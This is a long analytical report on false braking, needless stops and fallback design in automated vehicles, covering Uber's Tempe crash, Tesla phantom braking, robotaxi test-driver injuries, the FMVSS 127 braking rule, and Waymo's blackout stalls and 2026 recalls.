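Uber also reported that removing the hold had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. This only slightly weakens the original case for the hold, because the new tests took place on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. Uber had improved the rest of the software at the same time, so the hold might still have prevented many false stops in the older version.

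### Does an attentive operator justify the hold?

Uber's case for the hold was that a person in the driver's seat would brake if the danger was real. The cost rule for stops can include that person. Let p be the probability that an emergency the software detects is real, and h the chance that the operator then brakes in time. H is the extra harm that one second's delay does if nobody brakes, C_false is again the cost of a needless stop, and s is the share of false emergencies that clear within the second. The hold is worth having when

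(1 − p) × s × C_false > p × (1 − h) × H.

Suppose for illustration that H is 100 times C_false and that every false emergency clears in time. Without an operator, the hold is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1% of detected emergencies are real. With an operator who brakes in time in 95% of real emergencies, the limit rises to about 17%. The Tempe operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Even if she had always reacted in time when she was looking up, the limit would be about 3%. The NTSB gives no count of false emergencies, so we can't tell from its report whether the share of Uber's detected emergencies that were real was below these limits.

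The argument for the delay depends on false stops being harmful, and there is some evidence that they were. In 25 of the 37 earlier incidents, another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking, but a needless emergency stop at 45 mph risks such a collision. This supports some kind of filter, but not one that also blocks milder measures, such as gentle braking during the one-second delay.

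The one-second delay relied on an attentive operator, and the operator in Tempe was not attentive. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and in the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times. She broke a clear rule, but Uber had already caught 18 others breaking it, even though it seldom checked. That makes the delay hard to defend on the ground that no design can allow for every violation. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, testimony for a Senate committee, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) says that drivers in general are poor at monitoring automation, a finding that experiments have long supported.

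An attentive operator must also be able to recognise the emergency. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent, not when the software had made a mistake. Operators therefore had to make a distinction that the software could not, without knowing that it had detected anything. An alert at the start of the hold would have been less disruptive than a false stop, though operators would have learned to ignore it if false alerts were frequent. The alert would probably not have saved Herzberg. The operator looked up by herself about one second before impact, at most a fraction of a second later than she would have with an alert, and she turned the wheel about a second after that.

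Whether the operator has enough time depends on the hazard. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver in Tempe would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, because the road was lit and nothing blocked the view. Such a driver would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and the hold would hardly have mattered. But when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the driver and the software see the hazard at the same moment. A driver who takes a second to react then starts braking just as the hold ends, so even a perfectly attentive operator does not make up for the lost second.

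Finally, the operator is a useful backup only if she does not tend to fail when the software does. The software's good record was a cause of the operator's inattention. The NTSB notes that people are worse at detecting failures in automation that rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and after each uneventful trip an operator had less reason to keep watching for an emergency in which the hold would leave the braking to her.

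After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and began monitoring the driver with a camera. When the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

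## False braking in Teslas and in robotaxi tests

Uber held back emergency braking because it feared needless hard stops. In late 2021, Tesla owners began to report needless braking in large numbers, usually on a fast road with nothing ahead. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety and recalls, investigated for more than four years and closed the case in June 2026 without identifying any crashes. Over part of the same period, test drivers in robotaxis suffered whiplash and sprains in sudden stops. The harm from a false stop depends on how hard the car brakes, how closely other vehicles follow, and whether someone on board can cancel the braking.

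### Complaints about phantom braking

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing document of investigation PE22002, covers 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers complained of "phantom braking", in which the car slowed suddenly while adaptive cruise control was on. This feature keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. The complaints covered its use by itself and as part of Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more extensive driver-assistance systems.

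The investigation did not cover automatic emergency braking, a separate function that monitors for collisions even when the driver is in full control and sounds a warning when it acts. Emergency braking is a monitor with a fallback, whereas cruise control brakes as part of ordinary driving. A count of alarms would therefore not include phantom braking, just as it would not include a robot planner freezing in a crowd.

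In a typical complaint, a car traveling at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator, which overrode the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lane.

The table shows when complaints reached NHTSA. The agency published running totals for the first two periods and yearly figures from 2024. The figure for 2022 and 2023 is what remains of the total of 1,182. This assumes that the yearly figures, which NHTSA calls incidents, are also complaints.

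| Period | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2021 | 99 |
| 1 January to 16 February 2022, when the case opened | 215 |
| 17 February 2022 to the end of 2023 | about 800 |
| 2024 | 45 |
| 2025 | 19 |
| January to June 2026 | 3 |

Tesla received 25,731 reports, about 22 times as many as the agency. The two sources together had 25,900 after duplicates were removed, so most people who wrote to the agency had apparently also complained to Tesla. The combined total is one report for every 27 cars. The number of affected cars may be much smaller than the number of reports, because the document also gives a count of 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers without explaining which reports it covers.

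### Did the software updates fix it?

Tesla released two software updates, in February and March 2022, that changed the parts of the program that affect unexpected braking. Complaints eventually fell to almost nothing, as they would after a successful repair. But NHTSA noted that complaints rose around public events, including a Tesla recall in late 2021, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so some of the later fall may reflect fading publicity. Owners may also have grown used to the braking, or stopped using cruise control where it happened. A rate per mile driven would have separated these explanations better, but the closing document doesn't give one.

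NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but it did not call the switch the cause. A causal link is plausible, because a shadow can look like an object to a camera but returns no radar echo. A car that braked only when both radar and cameras detected an obstacle (two-out-of-two voting) would ignore the shadow, but it would also miss more real obstacles.

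The closing document does not explain how the updates worked. Tesla may have made the car better at recognising shadows, or just raised the threshold for braking. Either would reduce complaints, but a higher threshold would also make the car slower to brake for real obstacles. Drivers are much less likely to notice a slight loss of sensitivity than needless braking, so complaints alone can't show whether the detector improved.

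### Why NHTSA closed the case

NHTSA said the braking posed a "low demonstrated hazard" because the agency had identified no collisions, the cars stayed in their lanes, and the braking did not reduce the gap to the following vehicle enough to cause a crash.

If a car loses speed Δv and the car behind brakes in exactly the same way τ seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by Δv × τ, however quickly the first car slowed. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a loss of 20 mph (8.9 metres per second) shrinks the gap by about 13 metres. A driver following one second behind at 70 mph has a gap of 31 metres, which is enough. A false stop all the way from 70 mph would need 47 metres, so the cars would collide.

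None of the 25,900 reports involved a crash. If each report were an independent event and every crash led to a report, the share of reported events that end in a crash would be below about 1 in 8,600, with 95% confidence. But police might record a rear-end collision as the following driver's fault, and nobody might connect it to the cruise control.

NHTSA states in the document that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it reserves the right to act later. The agency also made no finding that the braking was acceptable.

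The result also depends on the driver being able to cancel the braking. A Tesla driver has an easier task than Uber's operator had, because the braking itself alerts the driver, who can end it by pressing the accelerator. Passengers in a driverless car can't do this, so the same false detection could slow the car for longer and set it back farther.

### A software update that made cars brake

Recall 21V-846, which preceded many of the complaints, did concern emergency braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), filed with NHTSA, gives the sequence of events.

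Late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new software version to owners who were testing an early release of Full Self-Driving. The update broke communication between two of the car's computer chips, but only when the car woke from a power-saving mode in which one chip was asleep. The neural networks that interpret the video then ran less regularly. When other vehicles were nearby, the networks could output a negative velocity for an object, presumably making a vehicle seem to approach when it was not. The car then gave false collision warnings or braked by itself.

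Owners began reporting the problem on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warning and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both. By evening, its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix. On Monday, they began sending out the corrected version and switched the two functions back on in cars that had installed it. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to issue a formal recall.

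Switching the monitor off was part of the first response, and it left some drivers without automatic protection against a collision for at most a day or two. Tesla had received 39 reports that were or might be related, from a group of 11,728 cars, or about one car in 300 within two days. A car needs emergency braking far less often than that. Under the cost rule, switching the monitor off briefly was probably justified, although restoring the earlier version on every car would have been the most cautious course. Each extra day would have made it harder to justify. Tesla filed its first version of the report on 29 October, with a slightly lower count of 11,704 cars, and by then only 17 of them still lacked the correction. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. Neither version of the report states whether Tesla told owners on that Sunday that their automatic braking was off.

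Engineers fixed this fault within days, while phantom braking took years to fade. They could reproduce the fault reliably because a particular sequence of events triggered it. When a camera system sometimes misidentifies shadows as obstacles, engineers have no single cause to remove.

### Injured test drivers at Waymo and Zoox

Robotaxi companies also employ people to sit in self-driving test cars. In late August and September 2026, several outlets summarised a review by the technology news site TechCrunch of injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety agency. The review covered Waymo, owned by Alphabet, and Zoox, owned by Amazon.

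SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries to test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's testers, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason, and the braking in at least two other cases had no clear reason either. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for debris that was not there, and told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

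Some of the sudden stops came from what BGR calls a "nogo" event, in which the whole driving system shuts down because of an internal problem. In these events, a monitor hands control to a fallback. The faults may have been real, and the stops may even have been necessary, but if a fallback injures the person on board, that harm counts against it whatever the trigger. A designer can reserve the hardest braking for faults that leave the car unable to steer or detect its surroundings.

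These records have several weaknesses as evidence about false alarms:

- They include necessary braking. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes needed, and without the cars' own recordings nobody outside the companies can separate the two.
- They include swerves, and Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* adds that some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots.
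- They cover workers, not passengers or people in other cars. A test driver may spend a full shift in the car, so one needless stop an hour adds up to many more jolts than a passenger on a short trip would feel.
- There is no matching mileage. Injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, drove more test miles, so a higher count does not mean that the cars braked worse. Waymo pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with human operators, and Zoox called its injuries minimal compared with millions of test miles, but neither figure is for the same years and places as the injuries.

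The cars were often not the ones that carry the public. Gizmodo mentions Toyota Highlanders that had been modified to carry test sensors.

The Tesla file contains no injuries and the robotaxi records contain two dozen because the reports were collected in different ways. Employers in the United States have to record a worker's serious injury, but a car owner with a sore neck doesn't have to tell anyone. The records therefore don't show that only robotaxi braking hurts people. The braking probably differed too, since a Tesla that slows by 15 mph in two seconds brakes at about a third of the force of gravity, much less than in a full emergency stop.

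According to The Washington Times (2024), NHTSA also opened a case on Zoox in May 2024 after motorcycles ran into the back of two of its vehicles that had braked suddenly. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report for truck drivers from November 2026, describes an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks that the agency opened in 2023 and that was still open. The investigation is based on 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle on the road, including some in which the truck stopped completely in its lane. Truckers have also blamed the shadows of overpasses for false braking, as Tesla owners blamed shadows on the highway.

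### Cardboard boxes by the roadside

A car can also stop needlessly for an object that its sensors detect correctly. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), researchers at the University of California, Irvine, tested the behavioural planner, the software that decides whether to stop, turn or change lanes. They examined whether someone could place ordinary objects near the road to make the planner stop the car permanently or abandon a turn or lane change that the route required.

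Their tool, PlanFuzz, searches automatically for such situations. The team ran it on three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. UCI News reports that cardboard boxes and bicycles at the side of the road made vehicles stop permanently on empty roads and at intersections. The boxes were real, so the planners needed a better way to determine which objects matter, and better cameras would not have helped.

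The researchers suspected that commercial planners are also cautious by design, because companies want to avoid any possible accident. They cite a Waymo car that got stuck in the middle of a road, forcing other drivers to pass in the opposite lane, and Waymo cars that hesitated at stop signs and were taken advantage of by human drivers. These are individual incidents, and the tests on Apollo and Autoware don't show how often a commercial robotaxi would stop for a box.

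The study adds the problem of people deliberately causing false alarms, which testing on normal roads does not measure. If a box at the kerb reliably stops one car, it will stop every car with the same software until somebody moves it, so a person who knows this can easily block a street. Lowering the braking threshold to improve safety may make such interference easier.

### What the US braking rule requires

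In May 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. Cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking* adds that the brakes must also engage automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

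To avoid any contact at high speed, a car must decide to brake early. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at speed v and brakes at rate a needs to start at least v / (2a) seconds before it would otherwise hit. At 0.9 times gravitational acceleration, that is 0.8 seconds at 31 mph and 1.6 seconds at 62 mph, not counting the time the brakes take to build up force. In the extra 0.8 seconds, the driver might have steered around the obstacle, or the car ahead might have moved off, so the earlier the car decides, the more often its braking will turn out to be needless. With a one-second hold like Uber's, a car traveling at 62 mph would have to detect the obstacle at least 2.6 seconds before impact.

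The standard also limits false braking, using two track tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails either test if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration to what the driver's own braking produces.

A drop of 15 mph in two seconds would exceed that limit, and a drop of 10 mph in three seconds would not. But neither test reproduces the sun and shadows that Tesla owners described, and the phantom braking came from cruise control, not from the emergency braking that the tests examine. A few runs on a track also can't reveal a fault that appears once in thousands of miles. The tests rule out a system that brakes at every metal plate or parked car, but they give little indication of how often a car that passes will brake falsely on the road.

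Surveys of car owners have found that drivers sometimes switch off warnings that annoy them, but the standard forbids switching off automatic emergency braking except in very limited law-enforcement circumstances. The ban keeps the protection on, but leaves an annoyed owner with no remedy except a better system or a different car. It would also complicate a response like Tesla's in October 2021, because the manufacturer would be switching off equipment that the law requires.

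Carmakers object that the standard will cause needless braking. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court in January 2025 to review it. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court put the case on hold that February while the government reviewed the rule. The group's head, John Bozzella, has warned that without substantial changes the standard will make cars brake unpredictably and frustrate drivers, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The group's members would have to pay for better systems, so they have a reason to stress this risk, but the argument from early decisions gives their warning some support. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual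 cost of $354 million.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The original deadlines stand unless the agency adopts the proposal, as Jacob (2026) points out in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. Some trade coverage, such as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, presents the delay as decided. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

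The agency's main technical reason for the delay is missed detections. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Manufacturers could pass more of those tests by making the same sensors more sensitive, but this would cause more false braking. The two extra years are supposed to give them time to build better systems instead. According to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*, NHTSA has also invited evidence on the dangers of unexpected braking and might reconsider its requirements if that evidence is strong.

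## Robotaxis that blocked roads, and robotaxis that failed to stop

Nobody on board a driverless taxi can cancel a false stop, so its operator must decide beforehand what will make the car stop and who will get it moving again. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, has had cars that were too cautious and cars that were not cautious enough. In December 2025 its cars blocked streets in San Francisco while they waited for a person to confirm that they could go. In 2026 some of its cars drove into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, and others stopped correctly but set off again too soon.

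### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns, but the cars sometimes send a request to a remote assistant for confirmation first. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the assistant sends advice but does not drive the car, which normally proceeds after receiving it. The request works as an alarm, and waiting for the reply is the fallback.

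Three days later, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But requests for confirmation spiked, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood in the road waiting for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new.

San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. Data that Waymo had given to the state showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, The Voice of San Francisco reports, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) adds that each lasted at least two minutes. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 cars had entered the outage area, so the average car made about two of these long stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a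 summary by SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, instead described the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars. There was roughly one long stop for every four successful crossings, although some cars probably stopped only because another Waymo was in the way.

The stops took up at least 53 hours of vehicle time, and probably far more. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

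Stalled cars caused harm that would not appear in crash statistics. According to SFCTA, they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo counted 62 cars that somebody had to retrieve. Its own roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved most of them, but first responders moved two.

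### What happens when every car asks at once

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose an operator has 50 remote assistants and each request takes 30 seconds, so that together they answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 140 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 every minute and reaches 1,200 requests after half an hour. A car that requests help at that point waits 12 minutes. If the rate then drops to 80 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another hour to clear.

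The model assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In a real fleet a waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue levels off, but only because many of the cars have stopped. With N cars, a capacity of C answers a minute and T minutes of driving between one request and the next, the average wait settles at

N / C − T minutes,

as long as that is longer than the time an assistant needs for one answer. Take 800 cars that each need an answer after 5.7 minutes of driving, which produces 140 requests a minute while they are all moving. The assistants can keep about 570 of them moving. The other 230 are standing at any moment, and the average wait is 2.3 minutes.

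The wait rises from 2.3 minutes to 10.3 if an assistant needs a full minute per request, perhaps because the junction on the screen is full of stuck traffic, or if the fleet doubles and no more assistants are hired. If the cars send requests half as often, there is no queue, because the assistants can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send only 70.

A needless check therefore costs little only when few other cars are making one. Suppose a check costs $1 when the answer takes half a minute, and the cost grows in proportion to time. After a 12-minute wait, the same check costs $24. If a missed hazard costs $10,000, then under the cost rule a car should check when the chance of harm exceeds 0.01% on an ordinary day, but only when it exceeds 0.24% during the backlog. A car with its threshold fixed at 0.01% will check far too often during the backlog. These figures also understate the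 cost of the fallback, since a line of stopped cars holds up buses, ambulances and other Waymos.

The illustrative fleet of 1,000 vehicles in the opening section made 360 false stops a day, spread across the city and the day. A power cut exposes every car in the area to the same trigger within hours, much as a common-cause failure can disable all of a plant's sensors together. An operator that staffs its help desk for the average day is prepared only for scattered stops. In March 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED, although a company manager said it could add more when demand rose.

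### Who could have prevented the backlog

Early on, several outside experts told Axios they suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the assistants. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a comment by Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, considers that possibility and two others. The assistants may have given advice that the cars' software rejected, or the company may have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo later described a backlog and did not mention a lost connection. A backlog fits a shortage of capacity but does not rule out poor sorting. Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived may have left cars waiting behind a car whose own request was still in the queue.

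Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure" in Fortune's report and argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, but Waymo did not suspend service until the evening. Waymo's incident manager told the supervisors that company protocol is to get riders to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips in progress.

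That reason deserves some weight, because the blackout also disrupted the city's trains and a cancelled trip would have left a passenger on a dark street. But the company could have stopped accepting new trips without ending current ones. A fleet operator can also monitor the length of the queue. In the first version of the model above, 400 requests are waiting after ten minutes. An operator that sent empty cars to park at that point would have had far fewer cars to rescue later.

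### Letting the cars decide for themselves

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. Chinmay Jain, one of its product managers, told the supervisors that the company can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Reducing requests is the most effective remedy in the queue model, where halving them removes the backlog.

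It also removes a check, and the evidence that the check was unnecessary is weak. KQED reports Waymo's statement that the cars crossed those 7,000 dark junctions without incident. If the crossings were independent, that record would put the risk below about 1 in 2,300 per crossing, with 95% confidence. At the costs in the example above, a car should cross without asking on an ordinary day only if the risk is below 1 in 10,000, so 7,000 crossings are too few to show that the check was unnecessary. Some of those cars also crossed only after an assistant had confirmed that it was safe, and Waymo has not published how often assistants answered anything other than "go".

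During a long outage the change is still worthwhile on balance, because each request means such a long wait. It is less clear how the company will recognise the next event that makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once, since that event may not involve traffic lights. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic during San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026. The city now keeps robotaxis away from large events with geofences, digital boundaries that the cars must not cross, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

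Mass stoppages also happen to companies other than Waymo, and for reasons other than power cuts. In 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. If the cause is a fault in a service that all the cars share, hiring more assistants may not help, because a car that can't rely on its own systems may be unable to act on their answers. Operators then need a way to move many cars without those systems, such as street crews or a manual mode that police can use.

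### Stopping, or pulling over, in the wrong place

A *minimal risk condition* is the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue. For four years, Smith has pushed for the standard that defines levels of driving automation to set a minimum quality for that state. A level 4 car must handle its own failures, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, in a way no human driver would, arguably belongs at level 3, whatever level its maker claims.

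Such a minimum would discourage cars from stopping wherever they happen to be, but moving to a better place can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from General Motors' Cruise. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, which eventually led the company to shut down, as LexisNexis summarises.

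Pulling over is normally the more considerate fallback because it clears the lane. After a collision with a person, it is safe only if the car has correctly located them, and the collision may have damaged or blocked its sensors. Staying put after a minor scrape blocks a lane for some minutes, but pulling over with somebody underneath may kill them. If that death is 10,000 times as bad as the blocked lane, the car should stay where it is even if there is only a 1 in 5,000 chance that a person is trapped. This rule is right even though a fleet that follows it will block many lanes when nobody is trapped.

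On railway tracks, by contrast, stopping is dangerous. In mid-November 2026, a Waymo car stopped on trolley tracks at Little Italy station in San Diego as the barriers came down. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian report based on local television, cites a guard who said two passengers got out before the empty car reversed through the lowered barrier and broke it. Nobody was hurt. The transit agency is investigating why the car stopped there, and Waymo did not answer questions about it, so it is unclear whether an alarm, a wrong turn or the traffic ahead caused the stop. Asianet Newsable, citing local reports, attributes it to a wrong turn.

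Whatever the cause, breaking the barrier was less harmful than risking a collision with the train. A driving program that never touches an obstacle, or that waits for an assistant to approve anything unusual, would have stayed on the track. With the 12-minute queue in the example, the assistant's reply would have come long after the train.

### Four ways of failing to stop

The recalls in late 2025 and 2026 were for robotaxis that failed to stop when they should have. Waymo, which owns its cars, can carry out a recall in the United States by changing their software or restricting where they drive, without bringing them back to a workshop.

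The first recall of 2026 concerned floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted for 3,791 vehicles, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The monitor worked, but the response was too weak. Uber's rule in Tempe had a similar effect, since it called for gentle braking when a collision was unavoidable. The report does not explain why the software only slowed the car. One possible reason is that shallow water is much more common than deep water, and a car that stops in a fast lane for every puddle will eventually be hit by another vehicle.

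Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. The pause suggests that the April restrictions were incomplete.

The handling of closed freeway lanes proved harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and gives the history. In six events on 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

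Waymo gave two causes for the May events, and either or both may apply to a given car. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone. Others gave too much priority to avoiding a different hazard on the freeway and steered into the closed lane to get away from it. The second cause is misplaced caution, and making the cars more sensitive to hazards in general could have made it worse.

The new software did not end the problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 6 November, a car also tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which police cars slow all the lanes so that somebody can clear debris ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that the car edged towards a gap, an officer blocked it with a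 cruiser, and the car went back to its place in the queue. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* remarks that no sign tells drivers what to do in this situation. Human drivers hang back because they can guess what the police want.

Two other recalls concerned cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then moved off too early. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped when an officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar fault in which cars that were stopped or stopping at a school bus would proceed while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

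| Situation | What the car did | What went wrong | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded fast road | detected the water and slowed | response too weak | kept cars away from such roads when floods were likely |
| Closed freeway lane | drove in at speed | missed the closure, or ranked another hazard above it | new software, then withdrawal from freeways |
| Officer directing traffic | stopped, lost sight of the officer, moved off | stop ended too early | new software |
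| School bus | stopped or began to, then proceeded | stop ended too early | new software |

Lowering an alarm threshold would have helped only with the closures that the cars did not recognise. In the last two rows, the car had the right information and then stopped using it. Uber's software made a comparable mistake when it discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassified her. A designer can make a car hold its stop for a set time after the reason for it disappears from view, but with a longer hold the car will more often wait at a junction that an officer has already left. The car could hold its stop safely until a remote assistant confirms that the officer has gone, but this would add another request to the queue.

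### Taking the cars off the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all its other markets, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for hand-directed traffic (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two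 Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo had already completed the hand-signal update, but it had not finished a remedy for closed lanes, so it was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

An operator's least selective fallback is to withdraw its cars from a type of road. Pausing all freeway rides removes the risk that a car will fail to detect a closed freeway lane, but it also prevents trips that would have been safe. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that the pause could change the routes, length and cost of rides in a state like California.

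A rough calculation can show when withdrawing from freeways is worthwhile. Waymo provides about half a million trips a week, or some 2.9 million in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If a tenth of them used a freeway, the 11 closed-lane incidents in that period amount to one for every 26,000 freeway trips. If losing the freeway costs each of those riders the equivalent of $5 in time, avoiding one incident costs about $130,000. With a death valued at $13 million and lesser harm left out, withdrawal is worthwhile if more than one incident in 100 would kill somebody.

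We can't tell from the record whether the true figure is above or below that. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents, but even if the chance of a collision were 24% each time, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 11. The victims would probably be road workers, who don't benefit from a faster taxi ride. An operator that counted only its own riders and revenue would keep the cars on the freeway too long, so an outside regulator has good reason to set this threshold.

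The calculation leaves out how riders travel during the suspension. Some will take a slower Waymo on surface streets, and others will take the same freeway with a human driver, who may be more likely to crash. If human drivers are much worse than Waymo on freeways, a long suspension could cause more deaths than it prevents. A short one gives engineers time to test, and Waymo continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

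### Did looser settings cause the misses?

There is evidence that Waymo made its cars bolder after complaints about blocked streets, but this does not establish that the change caused them to later drive where they should not. After the power cut, Waymo wrote that it was refining its confirmation checks "to match our current scale" and making its cars more decisive at dark signals. The company was relaxing a safety check partly because its fleet had outgrown the staff who answered the cars' requests. This was ordinary commercial pressure, since more assistants would have cost money.

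The school-bus recall is the closest thing to evidence that measures to keep robotaxis from blocking traffic can make them fail to stop when they should. The filing's description of the defect mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. Such a feature may have prompted cars to set off before a bus had finished loading, but that is an inference from where the filing mentions the features, and it does not show that Waymo loosened anything in response to complaints. The recall also dates from 10 December 2025, ten days before the power cut, so the changes after the power cut can't have caused it.

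No published evidence ties the other misses to a looser setting. The flood filing gives no cause, and the freeway filing lists failed recognition and wrong priorities. The crash at the hand-directed junction reportedly happened because the car lost sight of the officer. That crash could conceivably be connected to the power-cut update, because officers often direct traffic by hand when signals are out, and a car that no longer contacts an assistant there misses a chance to get information about the officer. But neither Waymo nor the regulators have drawn that connection.

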